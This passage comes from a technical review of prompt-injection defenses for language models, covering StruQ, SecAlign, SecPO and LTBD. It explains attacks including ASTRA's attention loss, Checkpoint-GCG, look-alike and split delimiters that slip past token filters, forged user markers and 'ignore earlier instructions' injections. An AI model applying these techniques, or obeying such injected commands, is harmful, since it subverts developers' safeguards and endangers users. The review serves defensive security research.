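This loss rewards only the change from the frozen copy, which is itself vulnerable. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, identifies this as a weakness. If the undefended model favors the injected answer by 40 units of log-probability, the change of 30 in the example above nearly eliminates the loss, yet the model still favors the injected answer by 10. *SecPO* instead compares the model in training with the undefended model's behavior on the same input without the injection, so examples where the injection worked get more weight. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this lowered the log-probability of the rejected answers to about −700, compared with −400 with ordinary DPO.

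SecAlign can start from a base model or from one that already follows instructions. Chen and colleagues gave the base models StruQ's reserved tokens and used the existing chat delimiters for the others. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the trusted instruction replaces the system message and the data replaces the user's message, with reserved tokens between them. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, only a space separates the instruction from the data, so only their order and content distinguish the two. The Mistral results are therefore a test of SecAlign's training more than of marking.

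### The original results

The SecAlign paper uses the same 208 AlpacaFarm examples and the same payload as the StruQ tests. It counts an attack as successful only if the answer begins with the word specified in the payload. It assumes an attacker with white-box access and full knowledge of the prompt. Besides GCG, it tests AdvPrompter, which trains a second language model to write suffixes for the target.

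| Model | GCG, undefended | GCG, StruQ | GCG, SecAlign | AdvPrompter, StruQ | AdvPrompter, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 15% | 1% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 84% | 4% | 0% | 45% | 8% |
| Llama-7B (base) | 97% | 60% | 14% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 95% | 41% | 1% | 7% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 98% | 43% | 9% | 18% | 0% |

No hand-written attack succeeded against SecAlign on any of the five models. A third optimizer, NeuralExec, searches for one piece of text that can be wrapped around many payloads, and its success rate was also 0%. SecAlign hardly changed the quality of the answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 85.9% on AlpacaEval with SecAlign, 85.4% without a defense and 80.8% with StruQ.

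In the table, GCG succeeded against StruQ on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 4% of cases, and AdvPrompter succeeded in 45%. Successful injections therefore existed for at least 45% of the cases, and GCG missed most of them even though it had the model's gradients. Chen and colleagues report the higher of the two success rates as their headline figure for each model, but that figure could still be too low because both searches could miss injections that work.

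The SecAlign paper also plots GCG's loss during the search. On the undefended model and on StruQ, the loss quickly dropped to near zero. On SecAlign, it leveled off above its starting value on StruQ. The paper presents this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the search got stuck, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

Other tests show that the SecAlign model had not learned to separate instructions from data cleanly. In one, the trusted instruction asked for a clearer version of a sentence that was itself a harmless command. In a manual check of 50 such inputs, the SecAlign model treated the command as text to rewrite in only 52% of cases, up from 16% for the undefended Llama-3 model.

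In *Meta-SecAlign*, the paper that introduced SecAlign's successor, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found a more serious fault when they applied the original recipe to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. With no attack present, the trained model completed 6.2% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 59.8% before the training. SecAlign's training set always puts the injection at the end of the data, and the model had learned to ignore the last instruction it read. When a trusted user request followed a system message, the model ignored the request and returned nothing. Placing about half of the training injections at the start of the data, with everything else unchanged, raised the score from 15.5% to 84.5%. The delimiters were correct throughout, so the model had evidently relied on position, either alongside the mark or instead of it.

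### Do GCG's gradients help?

GCG uses gradients to choose token swaps. If those gradients are no better than chance, the search is just guessing, and its failure against SecAlign is weak evidence that the defense is strong. Pandya and colleagues tested whether the gradients help by comparing GCG's swaps with random ones on 50 AlpacaFarm examples, using a 20-token suffix.

They ran two versions of the search, both with GCG's usual number of steps and candidates. The guided version chose its candidate swaps by gradient, and the unguided version drew them from 256 random tokens at each position. Both versions started from the same random suffix, computed the exact loss of every candidate and kept the best. They repeated the comparison up to five times per example with new starting suffixes, and averaged the difference between the lowest losses that the two versions reached:

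$$D_r = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{r}\left(\min_k L^{(g)}_\alpha(k) - \min_k L^{(u)}_\alpha(k)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of runs, $L^{(g)}_\alpha(k)$ is the guided loss at step $k$ of run $\alpha$, and $L^{(u)}_\alpha(k)$ is the unguided loss. A negative value means the guided version did better. The three distributions in the paper have means of 0.7, −0.1 and −0.2. Their standard deviations fall from 8.4 to 3.5 and then 2.5 as the number of runs per example increases. On a single run, either version could do much better than the other, but averaging over several runs removed most of the difference.

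The gradient may still help. With a standard deviation of 2.5 over 50 examples, the mean of −0.2 has a margin of error of about 0.7 at 95% confidence, so the gradient could lower the loss by as much as 0.9 on average. That would make the target word about two and a half times as likely. The test also compares losses instead of success rates. Still, a method that is supposed to require white-box access should beat random guessing by more than this.

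*ADAPT* (2026) found a similar pattern in feature visualization, where researchers search for text that strongly activates a chosen part of a model. The swaps that improved the result were spread almost evenly across the middle of GCG's gradient ranking, so the ranking missed many good ones. But the top of the ranking contained more than its share of improvements, including a few very large ones. The gradient seems to be informative but very noisy.

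A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a token's vector. Replacing the token substitutes an entirely different vector, for which the estimate may no longer hold. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the target's log-probability is a poor guide for this kind of search. Several published improvements to GCG still rely on the same gradients, so they don't solve the problem. ASTRA first minimizes a different quantity, then returns to the usual one.

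### ASTRA's attention loss

A transformer, the type of model used here, processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which determine how much information to take from each earlier token when the model computes the next one. A head assigns each token a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to the payload leaves less for the developer's instruction, the rest of the email and the delimiters.

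Pandya and colleagues reason that a model would follow the payload if it were the only text in the input, provided that the payload isn't harmful in itself. ASTRA therefore looks for tokens that make the model act as though the rest of the input weren't there. For head $i$ in layer $l$, the attention loss is the share of attention that does not go to the payload:

$$\text{AttLoss}^{(l)}_i(\mathbf{x}) = 1 - \sum_{j \in J} A^{(l)}_i(\mathbf{x})[n][j]$$

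The set $J$ contains the positions of the payload's tokens. $A^{(l)}_i(\mathbf{x})[n][j]$ is the head's attention weight on token $j$ from the last position, $n$, where the model is about to start its answer. If 5% of a head's attention is on the payload, its loss is 0.95. If the optimized tokens raise that share to 60%, the loss falls to 0.4. When the target output has several tokens, ASTRA adds up the losses for each token.

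A typical model has more than a thousand heads, and most have little influence on whether it prints the attacker's word. To find those that matter, researchers usually switch heads off one at a time and observe what changes, which is slow. ASTRA instead measures how strongly the log-probability of the target token $y$ responds to small changes in each head's attention on an input $\mathbf{z}$:

$$\text{Sen}^{(l)}_i(\mathbf{z}, y) = \sum_{k} \left|\frac{\partial \log P(y \mid \mathbf{z})}{\partial A^{(l)}_i(\mathbf{z})[n][k]}\right|$$

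Pandya and colleagues adjusted this sensitivity for input length and averaged it over inputs from Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset. They gave the least sensitive 75% of heads zero weight and weighted the rest by their average sensitivity. The total attention loss is the weighted sum over all heads. Computing the sensitivities also takes a gradient of the target's log-probability, which guided GCG poorly, but here the gradient only has to rank heads by their response to small changes, not predict the effect of replacing a whole token.

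The attack has two phases:

1. Run GCG's search procedure on the attention loss, so that the swaps increase attention to the payload. Keep the string from this phase that makes the target output most likely.
2. Start from that string and run ordinary GCG with its usual loss.

In the runs whose loss curves the paper shows, the first phase took 350 steps and the second took 150, for a total of 500, the same as GCG alone. Both attacks started from the same string and tested 512 candidates at each step. ASTRA took about twice as long on a 48-gigabyte GPU because it has to store and process the attention weights.

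Weighting heads by their clipped sensitivities gave lower losses than counting only the first layer, only the last layer, or every head equally. Pandya and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with random swaps for the attention loss. Its gradients may be more useful than GCG's usual ones, or the loss may be better at picking out promising strings once the search has computed their exact values, but the experiments don't separate these explanations.

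ASTRA doesn't need to forge a delimiter or a conversation turn. It leaves the reserved tokens in place around the data but makes the model give them less weight. A filter that removes forged delimiters therefore has nothing to remove, unless the optimized tokens happen to include a reserved one. The paper's description of its experiments doesn't mention excluding reserved tokens from the search or passing the finished injections through the filter.

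### Results by token budget

Pandya and colleagues attacked the defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which they obtained from SecAlign's designers. They kept the payload and the success criterion from the original tests. They drew 50 of the 208 examples at random but dropped 10 that their hardware couldn't handle, so each result is out of 40.

| Token budget (before + after the payload) | Llama-3, GCG | Llama-3, ASTRA | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, ASTRA |
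|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0 + 20) | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 (5 + 20) | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 (10 + 20) | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 (15 + 20) | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

At the original budget of 20 tokens, ASTRA was clearly better than GCG only on Mistral, where it broke 30 cases and GCG broke 13, a gap far too large to be luck. On Llama-3, ASTRA broke 8 cases and GCG broke 5, and a difference of three cases out of 40 is too small to show that one attack is better. ASTRA's advantage on Llama-3 appears only from 25 tokens on, where it broke 23 cases and GCG broke 13.

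Five extra tokens nearly tripled ASTRA's success rate on Llama-3, but their position may have mattered as well as their number. Every budget in the table has 20 tokens after the payload, and the extra tokens all come before it. In these models, a token's internal vectors depend only on the text up to that point. Text before the payload can therefore change how the model represents the payload and compete with it for attention, while text after it can only compete for attention. The experiment didn't test adding the five tokens after the payload instead, which would have shown whether position or number mattered more.

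Ordinary GCG's success rate also rose with the larger budgets, from 12.5% to 45% on Llama-3 and from 32.5% to 70% on Mistral. An attacker who added 15 tokens could break more than twice as many cases without any new method. SecAlign's threat model allows injections of any length, and an attacker can easily hide 35 tokens in a web page or email. Pandya and colleagues propose that designers test defenses over a range of budgets and consider a defense strong if attack success rises slowly. By that standard, SecAlign does poorly on both models, although the average loss seemed to level off at the largest budgets.

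With only 40 cases, the 72.5% result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 57% and 84%. Dropping 10 examples could also have biased the results in the attack's favor. The memory ASTRA needs grows with the square of the input's length, so the dropped examples were probably the longest, and StruQ suggests that short data favors the attacker. But even if ASTRA had failed on all 10, it would have broken 29 of 50 cases (58%) on Llama-3 and 33 of 50 (66%) on Mistral at the largest budget, far above the original 0% and 1%.

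A more important limit is that every case asks for the same harmless word, and ASTRA picks its attention heads for that word. To make the model print one word, the attacker only has to control the beginning of the answer. An attacker who wants private data from a conversation doesn't know the target text in advance, and Pandya and colleagues left such attacks to future work. The attack also needs a new search for each case, which requires the model's weights and the complete prompt. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger's assistant would rarely have both.

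### StruQ at the original budget

Against StruQ, the attackers ran ordinary GCG first and used ASTRA only on the cases where GCG failed. All attacks used a 20-token suffix.

| Defended model | Broken by GCG | Broken by ASTRA among the rest | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, StruQ | 28 of 40 | 10 of 12 | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 23 of 40 | 8 of 17 | 31 of 40 (77.5%) |

The combined rates are not directly comparable with ASTRA's 75% and 20% against SecAlign, because here the attacker had two attempts at each difficult case. GCG's results vary a lot between runs, so a second GCG run from a new starting string would probably have broken some of the same cases. Pandya and colleagues did not run this control.

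GCG alone gives a fairer comparison between the defenses. At 20 tokens, it succeeded in 70% of cases on Mistral with StruQ and 32.5% with SecAlign. On Llama-3, it succeeded in 57.5% of cases with StruQ and 12.5% with SecAlign. SecAlign's training made both models harder to attack than StruQ's did, but neither model came close to the near-zero attack success rates of the original tests.

### The gap between the original tests and the reruns

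GCG's success rate against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0% in the original tests and 12.5% when Pandya and colleagues ran it. The rates on Mistral were 1% and 32.5%. Both groups used a 20-token suffix and the same payload. Chance can't explain the gap on Llama, because zero successes in 208 cases rules out a true rate much above 1.4%.

The starting string may explain part of it. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* that the original tests began the search from a row of exclamation marks, as in GCG's first paper. Several earlier studies had found that GCG's success depends heavily on its starting string, so Pandya and colleagues recommend random ones.

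But the exclamation marks can't be the whole explanation. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues, who include some of SecAlign's designers, also started from 20 exclamation marks. They ran GCG once per case for up to 500 steps on all 208 examples. It succeeded in 28.8% of cases against SecAlign on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 53.8% on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, far above the rates originally reported. The models were newer and used a different chat format, with a separate role for untrusted input, so either change could have contributed. The larger model was also easier to attack, so the original results on small models are a poor basis for predicting how well SecAlign protects large ones.

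*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* also found that GCG did much better against SecAlign and StruQ than the original papers had reported. It points out that the original tests relied mainly on a single payload. The ASTRA experiments have the same limitation, but it can't explain why GCG's success rate rose with the payload unchanged.

Yang and colleagues found a good starting string another way. Fine-tuning changes a model gradually, and developers can save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. The early checkpoints are easy to attack. Checkpoint-GCG finds a suffix that works on an early checkpoint, uses it as the starting string for the next one, and repeats this until it reaches the finished model. With the same payload and test set, the attack succeeded in up to 96% of cases against SecAlign and 100% against StruQ.

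The 96% result shows that successful injections exist for almost every test case on at least one SecAlign model, and that GCG fails to find them from its usual starting point. It does not estimate what a real attacker would achieve, because outsiders normally have no access to these checkpoints, although someone with both the original and the defended weights can approximate them by blending the two. Yang and colleagues also found that their suffixes gradually moved the finished model's attention from the user's instruction to the injection, even though their search did not optimize for attention. This independently supports the idea behind ASTRA.

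ASTRA and Checkpoint-GCG both end by running ordinary GCG, and they mainly improve it by giving it a better starting point. SecAlign's training appears to prevent the usual search from finding successful attack strings, but it doesn't appear to eliminate them.

### How the designers responded

In the ASTRA paper, Pandya and colleagues thank SecAlign's designers for feedback on the attack. The designers don't cite ASTRA or answer it point by point in *Meta-SecAlign*. In a 2026 revision of that paper, Chen and colleagues concede that their newer model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, including gradient-based ones, and that prompt injection is not solved. The original SecAlign paper had warned that the defense couldn't provide complete security and might fail against untested attacks.

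Chen and colleagues have changed their view of which attacks a defense should withstand. In 2024 they assumed white-box access to test SecAlign's limits, but acknowledged that real attackers usually lack it. *SecPO* excludes attackers who have the weights from its main threat model, though an appendix reports some white-box results. They argue that gradient attacks produce unreadable text, which a classifier can easily catch by measuring its perplexity, or how improbable the text is under a language model.

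This argument is reasonable for the attacks as published, since both GCG and ASTRA produce strings that no ordinary email would contain. But the protection then comes from a separate detector, not the marked model. An attacker who knows about the detector can add perplexity to the quantity the search minimizes, as the jailbreak method AutoDAN already does. Nobody in this exchange tested ASTRA against such a detector, so how hard it would be to evade is unknown.

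The original claim of near-zero attack success also doesn't hold when white-box attackers are excluded. *SecPO* reports that recent adaptive attacks that need no gradients succeed more than 95% of the time against SecAlign's successor.

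## Look-alike delimiters: imitating reserved tokens the filter removes

StruQ and SecAlign both rely on a filter to remove reserved tokens from the data. StruQ's designers tested their filter with fake delimiters that looked similar to the real ones as text. But a model processes tokens as embeddings, and a string that looks nothing like a delimiter could have almost the same embeddings. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yuqi Jia and colleagues built fake delimiters from the ordinary tokens whose embeddings are closest to those of the reserved tokens. With these, GCG succeeded in all 75 test cases against StruQ and in 45 of 75 against SecAlign.

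### Finding the nearest ordinary token

Let $E(t)$ be the embedding of a reserved token $t$, $V$ the model's vocabulary and $R$ the set of tokens that the filter removes. The look-alike is the allowed token at the smallest distance:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\min_{v \in V \setminus R} \lVert E(v) - E(t) \rVert_2$$

The attacker finds $\hat{t}$ by comparing $t$ with every allowed entry in the vocabulary, which takes seconds, then writes the injection in the application's own format with $\hat{t}$ in place of $t$. If the distance between the two is small, the model's first layer receives almost the same input as from a real delimiter. The later layers should then respond similarly, unless training has made them magnify the difference.

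On base models, ordinary tokens could plausibly imitate StruQ's reserved tokens, because each reserved token's embedding starts out identical to that of the ordinary token it replaces. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with a learning rate of 0.000002, a tenth of the rate for Llama-7B, so the embeddings may not have moved far. SecAlign's preference training then adjusts only part of the attention layers and leaves the embeddings unchanged.

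The explanation doesn't apply to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model in Jia and colleagues' main tests. Its delimiters are the chat markers that Meta trained along with the rest of the model. There is no particular reason for an ordinary word to lie close to one, so even the nearest token could be far away. Jia and colleagues don't list the tokens they found or the distances.

They also don't say whether they ran the finished injections through the filter. This matters for the base models because the closest match for the reserved hash-mark token is probably the typed hash marks it was copied from, which StruQ's filter already deletes.

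### Attack success value

Jia and colleagues wanted to test many different payloads, so they could not simply check for one fixed word. They measured how well the model performed the injected task, and called the average score the attack success value (ASV):

$$\text{ASV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathcal{U}(y_k,\, a_k)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test cases. In each case, the attacker places a separator $z$, such as a fake completion, and then an injected prompt after the developer's prompt. The function $\mathcal{U}$ compares the model's output, $y_k$, with the correct answer to the injected task, $a_k$, which always differs from the correct answer to the developer's task. Suppose the developer asks whether an email is spam, and the email ends with a request to classify a film review as positive or negative. If the review is positive and the model answers "positive", the case scores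 1. For summaries and grammar corrections, $\mathcal{U}$ gives partial credit for overlap with a reference text.

ASV can understate an attack's success because a model can obey the injection and still get the injected task wrong. In one benchmark, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions it received directly, and a hand-written attack that injected the same kind of question reached an ASV of 0.46. The attack had apparently taken over the model almost completely, although that score looks like partial success.

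ASV can also overstate success. A model that ignores the injection may still answer the developer's four-option question incorrectly and happen to pick the answer the attacker wanted. The SecAlign model answered only 34% of these questions correctly without an attack. If its errors were spread evenly over the other three options, its ASV would be about 0.22 with no injection at all. The hand-written attack's ASV on this model was 0.14, so the attack may never have worked. Running the same cases without the injection would have measured these accidental matches, but Jia and colleagues report no such control.

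ASV measures something different for GCG, because the search optimizes $z$ to make the model output $a_k$ and can force a correct answer that the model wouldn't have found by itself. The attacker must know that answer in advance, as in the ASTRA tests. On the undefended model, GCG reached an ASV of 1.00 on both benchmarks.

### GCG with and without look-alikes

The first benchmark, OpenPromptInjection, combines seven language tasks, including spam detection, sentiment analysis and summarization. Each can serve as the target or the injected task, which gives 49 pairings and 4,900 cases. Jia and colleagues built the second, MMLU-PI, from 200 multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and paired them into 1,000 cases. They ran the hand-written attacks on every case, but to save computing time they ran GCG on only 50 cases from OpenPromptInjection and 25 from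 MMLU-PI. They tested the defended models that the designers had released.

The table gives the GCG results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 95% confidence intervals (calculated here by the Wilson method) in brackets. All the GCG scores are consistent with whole numbers of successes out of 50 or 25, so the intervals treat each case as a success or a failure.

| Defense and benchmark | Cases | GCG | GCG with look-alikes |
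|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, OpenPromptInjection | 50 | 0.80 (0.67–0.89) | 1.00 (0.93–1.00) |
| StruQ, MMLU-PI | 25 | 0.88 (0.70–0.96) | 1.00 (0.87–1.00) |
| SecAlign, OpenPromptInjection | 50 | 0.24 (0.14–0.37) | 0.46 (0.33–0.60) |
| SecAlign, MMLU-PI | 25 | 0.72 (0.52–0.86) | 0.88 (0.70–0.96) |

Only the gain against StruQ on OpenPromptInjection is clear by itself. Look-alikes raised the number of successes from 40 to 50, and chance would produce a gap that large about once in 800 experiments. Against SecAlign on the same benchmark, the rise from 12 to 23 is suggestive, since chance would produce such a gap roughly once in 30 experiments. The MMLU-PI gains of three and four cases are too small to support any conclusion. If both attacks used the same cases, comparing them case by case could give clearer evidence, but the paper reports only totals.

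In an appendix, Jia and colleagues repeated the experiment on defended models built from the Llama-3-8B base model. With look-alikes, GCG's ASV against SecAlign rose from 0.64 to 0.70 on OpenPromptInjection and from 0.68 to 0.88 on MMLU-PI. Against StruQ, it rose from 0.96 to 1.00 on OpenPromptInjection and stayed at 0.92 on MMLU-PI. Across both sets of models, look-alikes raised ASV in seven of eight comparisons and never lowered it, so they probably help GCG.

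It is less certain that look-alike delimiters help because they resemble reserved tokens. They also add tokens to the injection and give it a question-and-answer structure, and either could help by itself. A control with the same structure but randomly chosen delimiter tokens would have isolated the effect of the resemblance. The initialization theory predicts a larger gain on the base models, whose reserved tokens started as copies of ordinary ones. Against SecAlign on OpenPromptInjection, the gain was instead larger on the Instruct model (0.22) than on the base model (0.06), though with 50 cases each the difference could be due to chance.

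GCG's success also depended more on the task than on the delimiters. Without look-alikes, it scored 0.24 against SecAlign on OpenPromptInjection and 0.72 on MMLU-PI, and their intervals don't overlap. GCG may do better on MMLU-PI because a multiple-choice answer is very short, so the search has to force only a token or two.

### Hand-written attacks with look-alikes

Jia and colleagues also added look-alike delimiters to the Combined Attack, a hand-written injection made up of a statement that the task is complete, line breaks and a command to ignore earlier instructions.

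| Model | OpenPromptInjection | With look-alikes | MMLU-PI | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, undefended | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Instruct, StruQ | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Instruct, SecAlign | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Base, undefended | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Base, StruQ | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Base, SecAlign | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Jia and colleagues write that the look-alikes did not raise the ASV here, and suggest that the added text made the injection about twice as long and harder for the model to process. Their figures show no increase for SecAlign on the Instruct model, but StruQ's score tripled on OpenPromptInjection. On the base models, the look-alikes raised every score and nearly doubled most of the defended models' scores. With thousands of cases, changes of this size are not sampling noise, although some of the MMLU-PI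 increases could come from confused models making more accidental matches.

These results fit the initialization theory better than the GCG results do. Look-alikes helped on all the base models, where ordinary tokens should lie close to the reserved ones. On the Instruct models, they hurt or made no difference, except against StruQ. The attacks were still weak, and no hand-written attack on a defended model scored above 0.23.

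### Varied payloads

Jia and colleagues found that GCG, even without look-alike delimiters, did far better than in the original tests. They attribute the gap to their use of varied payloads instead of an instruction to print one fixed word.

Results from Chen and colleagues, who designed SecAlign, support this for hand-written attacks. The team also tested SecAlign on SEP, a benchmark of about 9,100 cases, each with a different injected task. A plain request to ignore the earlier instructions succeeded in 3.6% to 11.0% of cases, depending on its position in the data, whereas it had never succeeded with the fixed payload. The undefended model's rates on SEP were 39.5% to 64.0%, so SecAlign still stopped most of these attacks.

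The explanation is weaker for GCG, because Jia and colleagues changed more than the payload. They optimized text before the payload, while the original tests optimized a suffix after it. In the ASTRA experiments, success rates were much higher with a few optimized tokens before the payload. Jia and colleagues also don't report the number of optimized tokens or search steps, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from varied payloads and how much from a stronger search.

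### The cost in usefulness

In the original tests, StruQ and SecAlign kept most of the model's usefulness on AlpacaEval, but those tests compared the models with an older OpenAI model that the defended and undefended models both beat easily. Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with the undefended one. A model whose defense doesn't reduce its usefulness should win about half of these comparisons. SecAlign won 36.4% and StruQ won 21.6%.

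The defended Instruct models also got fewer answers right. On OpenPromptInjection without attacks, the undefended Instruct model scored 0.65, StruQ 0.54 and SecAlign 0.48. On MMLU-PI, the scores were 0.45, 0.35 and 0.34, respectively. The base models lost much less. Their win rates were 48.0% for StruQ and 55.0% for SecAlign, and their scores fell by 0.03 to 0.05, which is within sampling error on the 200 MMLU-PI questions.

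The arrangement of the prompt may explain part of the loss. The SecAlign paper reports that its Llama-3-8B models scored 65.3% on the standard MMLU test without the defense and 63.1% with it. On MMLU-PI, which puts the question in the data channel, the corresponding models scored only 42% and 37%. A model trained to ignore requests in that channel may be less likely to answer a question there, even when the developer has told it to. Such a side effect would matter to any application that uses a model to answer questions from incoming email.

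### Forged separators against StruQ

*Separator Injection Attack*, also from 2025, studies what happens when an attacker inserts the marker that opens a user's turn. It gave models two instructions and measured which one they followed, on a scale from 1 (always the first) to −1 (always the last). Four undefended models averaged 0.25 when the instructions were on separate lines and −0.91 when a user marker was between them. With the marker, the models almost always treated the text after it as the current request and dropped the instruction before it.

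StruQ reversed this preference. In the same test with the marker, undefended Mistral-7B scored −0.94 and the StruQ version scored 0.95. A forged marker evidently no longer made the model switch to the later instruction. But the StruQ version strongly favored the first instruction even without a marker, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it distinguished the forged marker from a real one.

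The attack puts a forged marker before the payload, sometimes with a fake reply. StruQ stopped it more often than a filter or a reminder that repeated the developer's instruction. StruQ failed mostly when the payload asked the model to reveal a secret string from its system prompt. Its training examples contain ordinary tasks from an instruction dataset, with no secrets to protect, so this payload was further from the training data than an order to print a phrase.

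The study also tested split markers, which resemble look-alikes. Inserting an extra character into the marker makes the tokenizer split it into ordinary pieces, which an exact-match filter misses. On undefended Llama-3-8B, attacks that asked for dangerous commands succeeded 19% of the time with the marker filtered out, 38% to 44% with a split marker and 58% with the real one. Split markers didn't help attacks on the secret string. Ordinary text can therefore reproduce some of a reserved token's effect even when the attacker hasn't chosen it for its embedding. The study didn't report split markers against StruQ, so the result applies only to the filter.

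Forged markers also made automated searches more effective, as look-alikes did for GCG. On undefended models, they raised a GCG variant's success rate from 23.3% to 97.7% and TAP's from 86% to 100%, while cutting TAP's queries per case from 28 to 8.8. These experiments used small samples and real markers rather than look-alikes, but they suggest one reason why look-alikes helped GCG more consistently than they helped the Combined Attack. A forged structure too weak to take over the model may still give a search a better starting point.

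### LTBD: training and testing on the same forgeries

Designers can defend against forged delimiters by including them in training. *LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds four delimiters that mark the beginning and end of the instruction and of the data. It trains only these four vectors, so an operator can add the defense to an open model without retraining the model itself. Half of the training examples contained no attack. In the other half, each example that included data received one of three attacks: a request to ignore the instruction, a fake completion or a forged boundary.

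LTBD's delimiters start as random vectors, whereas StruQ's start as copies of ordinary tokens. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, such as Llama-3-8B, these random vectors have a length of about 64. Ordinary tokens have much shorter vectors, so there is probably no look-alike nearby. The nearest-token attack should be less useful against LTBD, but Zhao and colleagues didn't try it.

Placing the delimiters at the boundaries greatly reduced attack success. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best hand-written attack succeeded in 23.1% of cases when the same four trainable tokens all stood at the start of the prompt, and in 0.5% when they surrounded the instruction and the data. This is better evidence that the mark matters than StruQ's ablations provided. However, moving the tokens also put one of them after the data, close to where the model starts its answer. That token could act as a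 learned reminder of the instruction instead of marking where the data ends.

Zhao and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew the design. They wrote five variants of the forged boundary, which imitated the end of the data section, the start of a new instruction, or both. They ran each on AlpacaFarm and reported the worst result for each of four models.

| Model | Plain injection | Worst of five forged boundaries |
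|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0% | 0.48% |

A rate of 0.48% corresponds to one success in 208 cases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that forged delimiters don't carry the authority of real ones. But the training set contained the same five variants, so the models had been trained to ignore exactly these patterns. The test shows that they could still ignore them when the instructions and data were new, but it is little evidence that they would ignore a variant they hadn't been trained on.

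A better test would train on four variants and attack with the fifth, or leave forged boundaries out of training altogether. StruQ came closer to this by using different sets of made-up delimiters for training and testing, although some strings in the two sets were very similar.

Zhao and colleagues also don't explain how the tokenizer handled the forgeries. If it split them into ordinary pieces, the attacker never produced a real delimiter. If it converted them into the four trained tokens, the model resisted perfect copies, which would be a much stronger result. The paper describes no filter, so the security of a real application would depend on which of these happens. None of the tests used GCG, TAP or any other search method, even though StruQ and SecAlign had already withstood hand-written attacks.

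Their comparison with older defenses does support Jia and colleagues on usefulness. Against GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 33.8% of the time without a defense, 27.9% with StruQ, 27.0% with SecAlign and 35.7% with LTBD.

### Learning the role or learning the attack

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, investigated the problem behind LTBD's test. A model can resist injections either because it has learned which channel to obey or because it has learned to recognize attacks. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two because attacks appear only in the untrusted channel during both training and testing.

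Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which trains models to rank instructions by source. They put an instruction to refuse certain requests in the system prompt, then added a sentence telling the model to ignore those limits, either in the user's message or in the system prompt. The model should disregard this sentence in the user's message but take it seriously in the system prompt, which the developer writes. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of requests with the sentence in the user's message and 74% with it in the system prompt. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. The training had made the model less sensitive to the source of the sentence, even though the model would have scored as almost perfectly secure on a standard injection test.

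Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples, so that it could not succeed by memorizing attacks. Its resistance to one set of attacks rose from 10% to 90%, but it still relied on shortcuts. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, the model's answers hardly changed, because it identified typical system tasks by their content. When they put a few harmless general sentences before the key instruction, accuracy on a test attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Moving the key instruction's position numbers further from the start, without changing any text, had a similar effect.

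Adding training examples reduced each shortcut, but Wang and colleagues expect others to appear. They instead left a gap in the position numbers between the system prompt and the user's message, which gives the model a stronger signal, and one an attacker can't type. Their criticism also applies to LTBD. Training on five forged boundaries removes those five weaknesses but may leave others, and testing on the same five can't show whether the model has learned to recognize the real boundary.

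### Roles inferred from style

An imitation may not need to resemble a delimiter, because the style of the text can outweigh genuine tags. Ye and colleagues extended their probe experiments to 200 real conversations and four open models. They put text written in the style of a user inside real tool tags, as happens when an agent reads a web page with a hidden command. The probes still assigned it an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output.

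Simply claiming that the text came from the user also worked. Ye and colleagues wrapped the same command in 212 templates, 24% of which made this claim. Those templates accounted for all of the top 5% by the probes' user score. Within this group, templates with higher scores still had higher attack success rates.

This offers another explanation for Jia and colleagues' results. Look-alike delimiters may help the attacker because they make the injection read like the start of a new request, and the distance between embeddings may not matter much. If so, deleting more tokens from the data would achieve little, since an attacker can signal a new request in many other ways.

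The evidence comes from ordinary chat models with 20 to 120 billion parameters that were not trained with StruQ or SecAlign. That training might weaken the link between style and role, or it might leave the link in place and teach the model to ignore familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes on defended models to find out which happens, but they haven't yet reported such a test.

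## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning against StruQ and Meta SecAlign

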